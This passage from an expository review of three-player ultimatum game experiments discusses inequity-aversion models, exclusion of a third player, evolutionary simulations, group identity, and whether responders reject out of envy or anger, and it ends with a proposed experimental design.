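Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion leads to the same conclusion. With the weights used earlier, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a selfish proposer keeps 5/7 of the money when only one responder must agree and 3/5 when both must. In a pair, however, the 5/7 applies only to *v*, so exclusion pays when *v* is above 0.84. This cut-off falls as responders dislike being behind more strongly, reaching 0.74 at *a* = 4 and approaching 2/3 as *a* grows further. With *a* = 0, exclusion never pays. Montero (2007), in *Inequity Aversion May Increase Inequity*, found a related effect in bargaining without unanimity, where responders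 may accept less because they fear exclusion.

### Even splits after repeated bargaining

Pairs settle on even splits in some experiments. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), 108 participants divided 300 points among three players or 260 between two, so *v* was about 0.87. A refusal passed the right to propose to someone else, and bargaining continued until a group agreed or ran out of time. Each participant played 20 rounds with changing partners.

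More than 86% of the groups ended in a pair. In the version where the excluded player got nothing, the proportion rose from 60% in the first five rounds to 94% in the last five. Equal splits between partners were rare in the first round of this version but made up more than 80% of the pairs' agreements in the last round.

The partners may have shared equally because a player offered less could hold out for more. A player offered 100 out of 260 can refuse and hope to propose next, or wait for a better offer from the third player, who would otherwise get nothing. If people had arrived with a firm norm of equal sharing inside a pair, even splits should have been common from the start. The data cannot rule out that they learned such a norm by playing. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, also found that an equal split between two players was the most frequent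 agreement under majority rule.

A second version of Funaki and colleagues' experiment suggests that people care somewhat about the player they exclude. Every player, including anyone left out, received 100 points more than in the first version. The gain from forming a pair stayed the same, yet the proportion of pairs rose from 78% to 95%. Funaki and colleagues suggest that players felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still receive something.

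Players who wanted to include everyone also had trouble doing so. In the original version, responders rejected 38% of opening proposals for a full group and 22% of those for a pair. When outsiders received 100 points, the rates were 65% and 17%. A responder who turned down 100 points, a third of 300, could hope for 130, half of 260.

### Can sharing with everyone survive?

Nishimura and colleagues asked which ways of sharing would last in a population where people copy whatever earns the most. A strategy in their model has three parts: the group size a player proposes, the offer to each partner, and the smallest share the player accepts as a responder. Players who propose a pair choose their partner at random.

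| Strategy | Group proposed | Offer to each partner | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | All three | 0 | 0 |
| Universally fair | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| In-group fair | A pair | *v*/2 | *v*/2 |

In the simplest version of the model, a strategy becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population average. A strategy is stable if a population that uses it returns to it after a small disturbance. When only these three strategies exist, universal fairness is stable for any *v*. If players may use any strategy in which they demand exactly what they offer, universal fairness is stable only when *v* is below 2/3, and in-group fairness only when *v* is above 2/3. The selfish strategy is always stable.

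Universal fairness fails when a pair can divide more than two thirds of the pie, because a newcomer can then earn more by offering one partner a third of the pie and excluding the other player. In a population of universally fair players who share a pie of 12, each player earns 4 in every role. If a pair can divide 10, the newcomer gives the partner 4 and keeps 6. The partner accepts because universally fair players demand only 4. Each player is the proposer a third of the time, so the newcomer earns (6 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4.67 on average, and others start to copy the strategy. If a pair could divide only 7, the newcomer would keep 3 and earn 3.67 on average, and the strategy would die out. The two strategies earn the same when a pair can divide 8, which is two thirds of the pie.

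The newcomer's extra income comes from the player left out. Excluding someone is profitable as long as the others still include everyone, but if everybody adopts the strategy, each group divides 10 instead of 12, and average earnings fall to 3.33.

In-group fairness can resist newcomers when *v* is high. If a pair has 10 units to share, each partner demands 5. A newcomer who included both partners would have to give them 10 of the 12 units and keep only 2, and one who offered a single partner less than 5 would be refused. If a pair has only 6 units to share, each partner demands 3, so a newcomer can include both and keep 6, twice what they would keep in a pair.

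These results also depend on the assumption that players demand exactly what they offer. Without it, none of the three strategies is stable. In a universally fair population, for example, a player who offers 4 but would accept anything earns as much as everyone else, because nobody makes a lower offer. Such players can become common by chance, and low offers then become profitable.

### What random drift changes

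To study this kind of drift, Nishimura and colleagues simulated a population of 50 players who changed strategy one at a time. A player usually copied someone else, but in about one change in a thousand picked a strategy at random. Under strong selection, players copied almost only the highest earners, while under weak selection chance had a large influence on whom they copied. The table shows the split that a player using the most common strategy in each simulation would propose, converted to a pie of 12.

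| Selection | Units a pair can divide | Group proposed | Split (proposer, responder, responder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | All three | (2,5,5) |
| Weak | 10 | A pair | (7,3,0) |
| Strong | 2 | All three | (8,2,2) |
| Strong | 10 | All three | (8,2,2) |

None of these splits is even. A proposer who forms a pair keeps 7 of the pair's 10 units, so one responder is left out and the other gets the smaller share. When a pair is worth little and selection is weak, the proposer gets less than either responder. Under strong selection, nobody is left out even when a pair can divide 10 units, but the proposer takes two thirds of the pie.

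Nishimura and colleagues also calculated what happens when random changes of strategy become extremely rare. When *v* is at most 0.7, proposers using the most common strategy propose the full group and offer each responder 20 to 23% of the pie. At the calculated values above 0.75, they propose a pair and offer the partner 25 to 32% of the full pie, with higher offers at higher values of *v*. The published version, *Evolution of fairness and coalition formation in three-person ultimatum games* (2017), gives 0.7 as the threshold under weak selection and puts the partner's share at 30 to 35% of the pair's money, which is less than an equal split even though the result is called "in-group fair".

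The predicted offers are close to those from Amsterdam. For *v* = 0.93, the model gives 30.3% of the full pie and the experiment 30.9%. The corresponding figures are 28.2% and 32.7% for *v* = 0.83, 22.2% and 23% for *v* = 0.7, and 20.7% and 25% for *v* = 0.4. Nishimura and colleagues consider the agreement surprisingly good. But the players in the model have no preference for fairness, so the agreement isn't evidence that the people in Amsterdam had one. The prediction of exclusion depends on weak selection and disappears in the simulations where players reliably copied the highest earners.

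### Partners who belong to the same group

In all of these games, the proposer excludes one of the other two players to get a larger share, and it makes no difference which one. Outside these games, people also leave others out because they feel closer to someone else or think someone else has earned more. These motives can lead to the same split, so experimenters have to vary one while holding the others constant to tell them apart.

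A simple way to remove the first motive is to have people divide money between two others, as Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2016) did. They prompted participants to identify with half the people in their session, then had them divide a sum between one person who shared that identity and one who did not. Neither recipient could refuse, and favouring one did not raise the divider's own share.

Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, let the divider keep some of the money too. Students in Frankfurt chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and Tremewan sorted the students into two groups, mostly by taste. Members of the same group then helped one another identify the painter of two more pictures, to strengthen their sense of belonging. Later, each student divided 12 tokens, worth 50 cents each, among themselves and two other people who had no say in the division.

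Recipients got about 2.5 tokens each on average when everybody belonged to the same group, and 2.29 when both recipients were outsiders. An outsider alongside a member of the student's own group got only 1.29. The students seem to have had little against outsiders as such, but they gave an outsider much less when they could favour a fellow member. This fits the idea that people share fairly with those they count as their own and neglect the rest. However, even outsiders in that position usually got something, and students typically kept more for themselves than they gave to anyone else.

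Group membership also affected who ended up in a pair. In another of Tremewan's games, any two of three players could agree on how to divide the tokens. When two players came from one group and the third, the outsider, came from another, the outsider earned 3.47 tokens on average and the other two earned 4.26 each. Majority players who proposed (6,6,0) sent the offer to the outsider 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they did not care about membership. Players showed little sign of discriminating when accepting offers. Most of the difference in earnings came from who was in the pair, and little came from how the pair divided the tokens.

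Tremewan's smallest comparison shows a difference in the same direction. Two players from one group bargained over 12 tokens while a third person had no vote. When the third person belonged to their group, the pair agreed on an equal three-way split in 3 of 12 cases and kept six tokens each in 8. When the third person was an outsider, the counts were 1 and 11 of 12. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

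Real identities can have a similar effect. In *What's in a Name?*, Holm (2000) used a game like Okada and Riedl's in a Swedish city and found that proposers were less likely to choose non-Swedes as partners. According to Tremewan's summary, Swedish proposers showed no sign of discriminating when they divided the money with their chosen partner. In both studies, shared identity influenced the choice of partner more than the division of the money.

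However, proposers do not always look for someone like themselves. In *Choosing bargaining partners*, Holm and Engseld (2005) let proposers select a responder by income and sex. Proposers preferred people with low incomes and chose women much more often than men. They may have wanted to help someone poorer, or expected that person to accept a smaller offer. A preference for similar partners can also appear in network simulations whose players have no group loyalty.

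### Leaving out those who contributed less

Merit cannot explain the exclusion in Okada and Riedl's game, because the players had done nothing to earn the money before the proposer chose a partner. When people have worked for the money, an uneven division may simply give less to those who contributed less. That is not favouritism in the sense used here, and it may reflect a norm that applies to everyone.

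*Favoritism and Fairness in Teams* (Dong and Huang, 2018) compares how merit and group identity affect the way people reward teammates. Participants in teams of three contributed to a joint project for 12 rounds and decided how to reward their teammates. In one treatment, they first joined groups based on their taste in the same two painters. Over all rounds, a teammate whose relative contribution was 10 percentage points higher received nearly 10 percentage points more of the money. Belonging to the same painting group had no statistically significant effect.

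Despite that result, identity may still have some influence once people can see who did the work. Dong and Huang calculate that they would have needed a sample of 4,221 to detect an effect of this size reliably, about three times their 1,440 observations. In the later rounds, most participants contributed the full amount and received equal rewards, which left few differences in merit to reward. The first round is more informative because contributions still varied. Rewards already followed contributions closely in that round, and the estimated advantage of being a fellow member was almost zero.

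## First question: do responders reject because of what another responder gets?

Suppose a proposer offers responder A 3 units of a 12-unit pie. An experimenter can hold that offer fixed and change either what the proposer offers responder B or what B receives if A refuses. The four views differ on whether either change should affect A's vote.

On the first view, a responder with a fixed threshold ignores both B's offer and whether B has money after a refusal. The responder in Bolton and Ockenfels's model ignores B's offer as long as the pie stays the same size, but cares whether B has money after a refusal. A responder who wants revenge on the proposer ignores B's money after a refusal, but becomes more willing to accept as B's offer rises, because the proposer then has less to lose.

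On the second view, both changes matter. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that A refuses less often if B would keep money afterwards. Under unanimity, it also predicts that A becomes more lenient, or stays the same, as B's offer rises. But if A envies B more than A envies the proposer, a better offer to B makes A refuse more often.

The third view does not specify why responders refuse, but it suggests that they will consider what a refusal can achieve. Halko and Seppälä found some support for this, as their responders accepted lower offers when punishing the proposer took both responders' refusals than when one was enough. On the fourth view, a responder who gets a fair share of what a pair divides accepts the deal even if someone else gets nothing.

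### Refusals that put the other player ahead

Kagel and Wolfe varied what the other player received after a refusal. In their game, a proposer split 15 dollars with two recipients, and a random draw then determined which recipient's vote would count. If that recipient refused, both they and the proposer got nothing, while the other recipient got a consolation prize of 0, 1, 3 or 12 dollars, depending on the session. Because proposers did not know whose vote would count, they could not win over the voter and neglect the other recipient, as proposers had done in Güth and van Damme's dummy game.

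Each session had 27 or 30 participants from two Pittsburgh universities. Participants kept their roles for ten rounds but changed partners. In every session except the one with the 1-dollar prize, both recipients voted before the draw, which doubled the number of decisions.

In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, any prize above zero should eliminate refusals. A voter who accepts the split (9,3,3) gets 3 dollars, a fifth of the total. Without a prize, refusing costs the voter those 3 dollars but makes the payoffs equal, which may be worth the money. With a prize, refusing leaves the voter with nothing while somebody else gets something, so the voter has less money and a share even further from equal.

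Fehr and Schmidt's model allows some refusals when the prize is small. Accepting (9,3,3) gives the voter a utility of 3 − 3*a*, where *a* is again the weight on being behind. Refusing gives −(*a*/2) × the prize, because the voter is then behind only the other recipient. The voter therefore refuses if *a* is above 1 when there is no prize, or above 2 when the prize is 3 dollars. Once the prize reaches 6 dollars, refusing leaves the voter at least as far behind as accepting does, so nobody should give up 3 dollars to refuse. A prize of 12 dollars rules out refusals of almost any offer.

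| Prize for the other recipient | Refusals of (9,3,3) in Fehr and Schmidt's model | Refusals of all offers | Refusals of offers near $3 | Refusals of offers near $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | If *a* is above 1 | 41 of 200 (21%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| $1 | If *a* is above 1.2 | 15 of 100 (15%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| $3 | If *a* is above 2 | 33 of 180 (18%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
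| $12 | Never | 43 of 200 (22%) | 15 of 53 (28%) | 6 of 58 (10%) |

The overall refusal rate stayed near 20% whatever the prize. In the 12-dollar session, voters refused 39 of the 193 offers that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts everyone will accept. They refused mainly low offers, as in the two-player game. Across all sessions, they refused 80% of offers below 2.50 dollars (half of an equal share) and 12% of higher ones.

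The overall rates slightly understate the effect of the prize, because the offers differed between sessions. Almost half of the offers in the session without a prize were close to 5 dollars, which hardly anyone refuses, compared with a fifth in the 12-dollar session. If voters without a prize had faced the 12-dollar session's offers and refused offers of each size as often as before, they would have refused about 29% of them. Voters in the 12-dollar session refused 22%, so the largest prize may have prevented about a quarter of the refusals. This estimate is rough because there were very few offers of some sizes. Kagel and Wolfe's regressions also show slightly more acceptance with a prize for offers of the same size, but the effect is weakest with the 12-dollar prize, where both models predict a very large one.

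In a second experiment with 21 people, Kagel and Wolfe tried to make the other recipient harder to ignore. Everyone started with 15 dollars, and a refusal cost the other recipient 10 dollars. Voters still refused 14% of offers, compared with 15 to 22% in the earlier sessions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14 people voted, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. But at least some people were willing to make the other recipient lose money to punish the proposer.

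These experiments show that how much the other recipient gets after a refusal has little influence on most votes. They are less informative about favouritism, because 71% of the proposals in the main experiment gave both recipients the same amount. Voters therefore seldom had the chance to object to the other recipient getting a better offer.

### The same payoffs for different people

The voters in Pittsburgh may have disliked inequality only when it benefited the proposer. In *Fairness in bargaining*, Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005) tested this by swapping the positions of the proposer and a third player who had no vote. They ran two kinds of games with 90 participants, in groups of a proposer, a responder and a third player.

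In one kind of game, the proposer divided 10 dollars with the responder, and the third party collected a payment of 0, 5 or 10 dollars if the responder refused. In the other, the proposer divided 10 dollars between the responder and the third party, and the proposer collected the payment if the responder refused. The table shows the outcomes when the responder is offered 2 dollars and the payment is 10 dollars.

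| Who collects after a refusal | Responder's vote | Proposer | Responder | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | Accept | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Third party | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Proposer | Accept | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Proposer | Refuse | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both games, the responder chooses between getting 2 dollars while the others get 8 and 0, and getting nothing while the others get 10 and 0. A model based only on how much people receive must therefore predict the same vote in both games. Fehr and Schmidt's model and Bolton and Ockenfels's model both predict that the responder accepts.

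At every level of the payment, responders refused more often when the third party would collect it than when the proposer would. The difference was largest at 5 and 10 dollars, where a refusal either took money from the proposer or gave the proposer some, depending on who collected the payment. Proposers who stood to collect 5 or 10 dollars offered the minimum of 1 dollar in more than half of cases, presumably hoping to provoke a refusal. Responders still mostly accepted, which makes sense if they refuse in order to hurt the proposer.

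But anger at the proposer does not explain every refusal. When the proposer divided money between the other two players and was paid zero for doing so, the proposer earned nothing either way, so a refusal hurt only the responder and the third party. A responder who cared only about the proposer's intentions had no reason to refuse, and one who compared earnings only with the proposer was not behind. Yet responders refused significantly more often in this game than when the proposer would have collected 5 or 10 dollars.

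Fehr and Schmidt's model does better here. If the third party gets 8 dollars and the responder 2, a responder with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 has a utility of −1.5 from accepting and zero from refusing, and so refuses. If the proposer would collect 10 dollars after a refusal, refusing gives −5, so the responder accepts. Some people therefore seem to mind getting less than a third party who has no vote, but they mind more when it is the proposer who gets more than they do.

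When the third party collected the payment, responders refused more often at 5 dollars than at either 0 or 10, which fits none of the theories. Every session used the payments in the order 10, 0, 5 within each kind of game, so the 5-dollar version always came last. That order may have caused the extra refusals.

### When both responders have a vote

The third party in these games had no vote, so the responder might have regarded that person as a bystander. Riedl and Výrašteková gave both responders a vote and varied the offer to each. Their 22 proposers and 44 responders were students in Vienna, and the pie was 3,000 points, worth about 20 dollars. Each responder received a sheet listing every combination of offers to the two responders and circled those he or she would accept.

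Responders filled in such a sheet for each of the three treatments. In all three, a single refusal left the proposer with nothing. The other responder lost their share under unanimity, kept it under partial agreement, and in the transfer version kept it and also received the refuser's share.

Because the sheets cover every possible proposal, they show how each responder's demands changed with what the other responder was offered. Riedl and Výrašteková sorted nearly all the strategies into a few types. A responder with an "altruistic" strategy demands less as the other's offer rises. If the pie is 12, this responder might refuse (9,3,0) but accept (6,3,3), where the shares go to the proposer, this responder and the other responder, in that order. A responder with a "spiteful" strategy demands more as the other's offer rises, and might accept (6,3,3) but refuse (3,3,6).

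| Strategy | Unanimity | Partial agreement | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any positive offer | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Has a higher threshold for his or her own share only | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| "Altruistic" | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| "Spiteful" | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| "Altruistic" when the other's offer is low, "spiteful" when it is high | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| "Spiteful" when the other's offer is low, "altruistic" when it is high | 1 | 1 | 2 |
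| Accepts only splits close to equal for all three | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In each treatment, about half of the responders ignored the other responder's offer: 22 of 44 under unanimity, 25 under partial agreement and 23 in the transfer version. Eighteen did so in all three. Their thresholds ranged from zero to 1,000 points, a third of the pie. The rest took it into account, but in different ways.

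The votes are not enough to justify the label "altruistic." A responder who rejects (9,3,0) but accepts (6,3,3) may simply object to the proposer keeping 9, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

The "spiteful" strategies are better evidence of comparison between responders. A higher offer to the other responder reduces the proposer's share, so a responder concerned only about the proposer should become more lenient. Under unanimity, five people became stricter, and a sixth did so over part of the range. On this evidence, about one responder in seven clearly resented the other's better offer. More may have felt some envy but reacted more strongly to the proposer's share, which would have hidden it.

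The proportion may be higher when the responders' offers come from separate pies. Riedl and Výrašteková sorted the 40 responders in Knez and Camerer's parallel games in the same way and found 19 with thresholds on their own share, 13 "spiteful" and 8 "altruistic". But those responders were also paid unequal amounts for refusing, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

On average, responders were most likely to accept a given offer when the other responder was offered the same amount. Acceptance fell as the two offers moved apart, although it rose again when the other's offer was very high. This average includes people who reacted to the other's offer in opposite ways and many who did not react to it.

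### How well the models fit individuals

Riedl and Výrašteková also asked whether any model could predict the same person's strategy in all three treatments. Six responders behaved like selfish players throughout, and another twelve fitted a fixed threshold. One fitted Bolton and Ockenfels's model, and Riedl and Výrašteková counted none that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's.

The count for Fehr and Schmidt may be slightly too strict. Two people used an "altruistic" strategy in every treatment. The model allows this in the transfer version if a responder thinks the other responder is likely enough to accept. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a probability above 37.5% is enough. Even if both people count as successes, the model accounts for at most 2 of 44 people.

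This test is demanding because a person who departs from the predicted pattern in even one of the three games counts as a failure. A model can describe average behaviour reasonably well even if it fails for nearly every individual. But Fehr and Schmidt's model explains refusals by individual preferences, so such a poor result is a serious problem for it.

The changes between treatments are harder to interpret. On average, responders accepted 55% of all possible proposals under both unanimity and partial agreement, and 63% in the transfer version. Strategies that were "spiteful" over at least part of the range rose from 6 to 9 to 13, while purely "altruistic" ones fell from 10 to 5 to 4. Riedl and Výrašteková suggest that people became more spiteful when refusing would enrich the other responder.

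However, all participants played the treatments in the same order: unanimity, partial agreement, transfer. They learned no results until the end, so they could not have adjusted to other people's decisions. But they could have become more lenient with practice, grown tired of a large table, or interpreted each new rule by contrast with the previous one. Half of the participants should have played the treatments in reverse order.

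Even if the treatments did cause the change, envy is only one possible reason. The transfer rule lowers the threshold even of someone who does not care about the other responder, as calculated earlier. Among the 18 people who used thresholds throughout, demands did fall from one treatment to the next. Riedl and Výrašteková prefer another explanation, which they admit is speculative. People may regard the share on offer as already theirs and dislike giving it to somebody else.

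The equal acceptance rates under unanimity and partial agreement also contrast with Halko and Seppälä's experiment in Helsinki, where responders almost always accepted if doing so guaranteed them their share. The difference may be due to method, since the Vienna figures include many terrible proposals that few real proposers would make, and the Helsinki sample was very small.

### Whom responders choose to punish

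In all of these games, the rules fix who loses money when a responder refuses. Pfister and Böhm (2012), in *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, let the responder choose which other player would lose. A proposer split a sum with an active responder and a third party. The responder could accept, or could refuse and take away either the proposer's share or the third party's. A responder who refused also lost their own share, while the remaining player kept theirs.

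In the first study, 127 students made hypothetical choices about six divisions of 100 euros. The responder's share was 1 or 20 euros, and the third party's was 1, 20 or 40. Participants accepted in 46.1% of cases, penalised the proposer in 50.1% and penalised the third party in 3.8%. The few penalties against the third party do not look like envy, because 12 of the 29 came when the third party had only 1 euro, never more than the responder's share.

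The second study used real payments, though the proposers were fictitious. Each of 118 students saw one division of 20 euros; 79 accepted and 39 refused. Every refusal was against the proposer.

Before deciding, participants rated their anger at the proposer and their envy of the third party. They did feel envy, and it rose the more the third party's payoff exceeded their own. Anger rose the more the proposer's payoff exceeded their own. Angrier participants were more likely to refuse, but envy did not predict refusal once Pfister and Böhm controlled for anger and perceived unfairness. They conclude that people consider anger, but not envy, an acceptable reason to act.

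That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond what the choices show. Nobody could take money from both players at once, so a responder who felt both angry and envious had to decide which feeling mattered more. Penalising the third party would also have let a greedy proposer keep everything. The results show that responders usually act on anger rather than envy, which is possible even if envy is common. Having to rate their envy just before voting may have made participants reluctant to act on it.

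A responder who resents favouritism may want to punish the proposer, who decided the shares, rather than the third party who benefited. To detect this, we need to check whether responders reject the proposer's offers more often as the third party's share rises.

Responders did not do this in either study, but the design makes the result hard to interpret. The total was fixed, so the proposer's share fell whenever the third party's rose. In the hypothetical study, when the responder had 20 euros, acceptance rose from about 60% to 85% as the third party's share went from 1 to 20 euros and the proposer's fell from 79 to 60. Acceptance then dipped slightly when the third party and the proposer each got 40 euros. The dip was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if a mild dislike of getting less than the third party offset the effect of the proposer's smaller share.

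### Responders who object to neglect

Another experiment seems to contradict the finding that responders ignore a powerless third player. Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, had 18 pairs of students in Vienna introduce themselves to each other before playing. One student in each pair became the responder and the other a dummy player. They then saw 324 proposals for dividing 12, 15 or 18 euros. Human proposers had made half of these in advance, and a computer generated the rest.

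The researchers compared divisions in which each recipient got either a third of the sum or less than 15%. The table gives the median responder's acceptance rate.

| Responder's share | Dummy's share | What the proposer keeps | Acceptance, human proposals | Acceptance, computer proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | A third | A third | 100% | 100% |
| A third | Below 15% | More than half | 52% | 67% |
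| Below 15% | A third | More than half | 33% | 29% |
| Below 15% | Below 15% | More than 70% | 0% | 2% |

In the newer experiment, when responders got a third and the dummy got little, the median responder accepted only about half of the proposals. Responders in Güth and van Damme's experiment accepted almost every such division. Meeting the dummy beforehand may explain the difference. The students in the newer experiment also faced hundreds of proposals, only four of which counted for payment, so refusing any one cost them very little on average.

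The refusals may have had more to do with the proposer's share than with the dummy's. Reducing the dummy's share from a third to less than 15% raises the proposer's from a third to more than half. Responders who received little were more willing to accept when the dummy got a third. Envy of the dummy would have made them less willing, but the proposer's smaller share could explain the result.

Yet they treated the computer's proposals much the same way. A computer has no selfish intentions to punish and cannot enjoy the money it keeps. If anger at a greedy person caused most of the refusals, responders should have been much more lenient towards a machine. They may have carried over a habit, since human and computer proposals alternated within the same session. They may also have applied a rule about acceptable divisions, whoever proposed them.

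Responders also differed widely. When only the dummy received little from a human proposer, the median responder accepted 52% of the proposals, but a quarter of responders accepted no more than 24% and another quarter accepted at least 97%.

Experiments with separate pies provide clearer evidence that another person's offer matters. In the experiment in Beijing by Li and colleagues, students accepted 3 of 10 yuan in 87% of cases when the other responder was offered 1 yuan, but in only 71% when the other responder was offered 5. The proposer kept 7 yuan of the student's own pie in both cases, but kept 16 yuan in total in the first case and 12 in the second. Anger at the proposer's total earnings should therefore have made students more likely to accept in the second case. Students who were offered half accepted at least 96% of the time, whatever the other responder was offered.

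Only part of this effect seems to depend on another responder. When the other offer came from a second proposer to the same student, acceptance fell from 90% to 79% over the same range, a drop of 11 percentage points, compared with 16 when there was another responder. The two experiments used different participants, so the difference between the drops is only a rough estimate of how much the other responder added.

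### Three ways to reconcile the results

One way to defend the inequity models is to assume that responders compare themselves only with the proposer, which would explain why consolation prizes had so little effect. Kagel and Wolfe were reluctant to accept this defense, because a model is much less useful if researchers have to choose a new comparison group for every game.

The assumption that responders compare themselves only with the proposer also fails in some experiments. It cannot explain why Bereby-Meyer and Niederle's responders rejected offers when the proposer earned nothing either way, or why a minority of responders in Vienna became stricter as the other responder's offer rose. The comparison group may depend on who is ahead and who has the most obvious claim to equal treatment. This is plausible, but it predicts little until someone specifies when each comparison applies.

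Anger at the proposer is a better-supported explanation. It explains why responders seldom care whether other players get money after a refusal but care a great deal whether the proposer does. It also fits the choices in the three-option game. The main evidence against it is that some responders refused even when this could not hurt the proposer, and that responders treated human and computer proposals similarly.

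A recent experiment shows that responders will also act against a proposer when they all receive the same amount. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 Finnish students into groups of one proposer and three responders for 20 rounds. The proposer always gave the three responders equal amounts. In three of the four conditions, each responder could then pay up to 10 points towards a joint attempt to take away the proposer's share. The chance of success rose with the total paid, and responders kept any points they had not spent, even if the attempt succeeded.

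In a single round, a selfish responder would let the others pay, but many responders contributed. Their willingness to contribute did not depend on how easy it was to succeed, although those in the hardest condition became more accepting of unequal offers as the game went on. Because all responders received the same offer, these results show that collective resistance does not require envy between responders. However, the groups stayed together throughout, so some responders may have paid to get better offers later. The uniform offers also prevent any test of how responders react to favouritism.

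The third possibility is that responders differ. Some look only at their own share, some object to the proposer's share, and a minority resent another responder getting more than they do. This fits the Vienna strategies and the wide range of responses to a neglected dummy. If so, an average effect near zero is weak evidence that nobody cares what other responders get, because a consolation prize might make envious people accept more often and generous people refuse more often, with little change in the overall acceptance rate.

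A theory of mixed types can become too flexible, though, since enough types will fit almost any set of votes. It works only if people are reasonably consistent, and only 26 of the 44 responders in Vienna used the same broad kind of strategy in all three treatments. The other 18 may have been responding to the new rules or the order of play, or they may have switched at random. Repeating one treatment with the same people would have shown how much of the switching was noise.

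On current evidence, responders make most rejections because of their own share and the proposer's behaviour. A better offer to another responder seems to matter to a minority, and more so when the offers are easy to compare. The size of that minority is uncertain because, in most of these experiments, the proposer's share changed along with the other responder's.

### An experiment that could settle the question

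The solution is to let the size of the pie vary. The experimenters could offer proposers a menu that includes (5,5,5) and the following four splits, again with the proposer's share first and then A's and B's:

(6,3,0), (6,3,3), (6,3,6) and (9,3,3).

A gets 3 in all four allocations. In the first three, the proposer also keeps the same amount, so only B's share changes. The last two have the same total, but the proposer and B get 6 each in one, and 9 and 3 in the other. Both responders would vote under a unanimity rule. The proposer could also offer an equal split, so that giving A only 3 is a real choice.

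| Explanation | Predicted pattern of A's refusals |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold in money | The same for all four splits |
| Bolton and Ockenfels's model | Fewest for (6,3,0), more for (6,3,3), most for (6,3,6) and (9,3,3) equally |
| Fehr and Schmidt's model | Fewest for (6,3,3), most for (6,3,6) and (9,3,3) equally |
| Comparison with the proposer alone | The same for the first three, more for (9,3,3) |
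| Stronger comparison with B than with the proposer | Most for (6,3,6) |

If refusals are most common for (6,3,6), a second treatment in which B keeps the 6 units even if A refuses could show why. Someone who dislikes having less money than B should then refuse less often, because refusing widens the gap. Someone who objects to unequal treatment could still refuse. In a third treatment, a computer would choose the split while a real person still received the proposer's share. Refusals should fall if A objects to the proposer's favouritism, but not if A envies B.

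The participants could also propose a split themselves. In the two-player theory of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, people with moral concerns dislike demanding more as responders than they would offer as proposers. Comparing participants' choices in both roles would show whether those who refuse (6,3,6) would themselves treat two responders equally.

Some responders could vote on all the splits in random order, which would reveal individual types. Others should see only one split, to check whether a list of alternatives prompts people to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, each single-split group would need roughly 290 responders, more than six times as many as took part in Vienna.

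## Second question: do proposers treat responders equally from conviction or from need?

A proposer who gives each of two responders 3 units of a 12-unit pie may believe that they deserve equal treatment, or may need both votes. An experimenter can separate these motives by requiring only one responder to accept. A proposer who acted out of need can then offer one of them nothing, while one who acted out of conviction should still treat them equally.

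Equal offers under unanimity are therefore weak evidence of conviction. In Riedl and Výrašteková's experiment, 60 of 66 proposals treated the two responders alike. Of the 18 proposers studied by Halko and Seppälä, only one offered the responders different amounts under unanimity, and only two did so under partial agreement. But in all of these games, the proposer earned nothing unless both responders accepted.

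The test can also mistakenly indicate conviction. A proposer who makes the same offer under both rules may have firm principles, or may not have worked out how the rule changes the chance of acceptance.

### Groups of five and ten

Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, varied the acceptance rule in an experiment with 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned 100 people to each combination of group size (5 or 10 players) and rule (single acceptance or unanimity). Participants who passed a test on the rules stated how much of the pie they would offer the responders in total, and the smallest total they would accept as responders. The researchers formed random groups and paid everyone 40 cents plus a bonus of up to 60 cents, depending on the outcome.

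The table adds what the average offers mean for each player. All amounts are percentages of the pie.

| Players | Rule | Total offer | Each responder gets | Proposer keeps | Smallest total accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Single acceptance | 27.9 | 7.0 | 72.1 | 17.9 |
| 5 | Unanimity | 32.8 | 8.2 | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| 10 | Single acceptance | 26.5 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 20.2 |
| 10 | Unanimity | 35.4 | 3.9 | 64.6 | 23.4 |

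Offers were clearly higher under unanimity in both group sizes, as we would expect if proposers respond to need. Responders' demands rose too, but the increase was statistically significant only in the smaller groups. Santos and colleagues conclude that stricter rules lead to fairer outcomes.

The outcomes were still far from group fairness. An equal split among ten players requires a total offer of 90%, but the average offer under unanimity was 35.4%. Split equally, that would give each responder about 4% of the pie, and the proposer would keep 16 times as much as each responder. Under single acceptance, the ratio would be 25 to 1.

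Proposers seem to have treated the group as a single party. If they had wanted to give each responder a certain amount, they would have offered much more in total to nine responders than to four. Under unanimity, offering nine responders 8.2% each would have brought the total to 74%, but it rose by less than 3 percentage points. Under single acceptance, the total fell slightly. Responders also seem to have treated the group as a single party. Their average demand in the larger groups was 23.4%, which is similar to an ordinary threshold in the two-player game but amounts to only 2.6% each.

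The question may have encouraged participants to divide the pie between two sides, because they named a total rather than an amount per person. Asking half of them how much each responder should get would show whether they preferred that split or had not worked out each responder's share.

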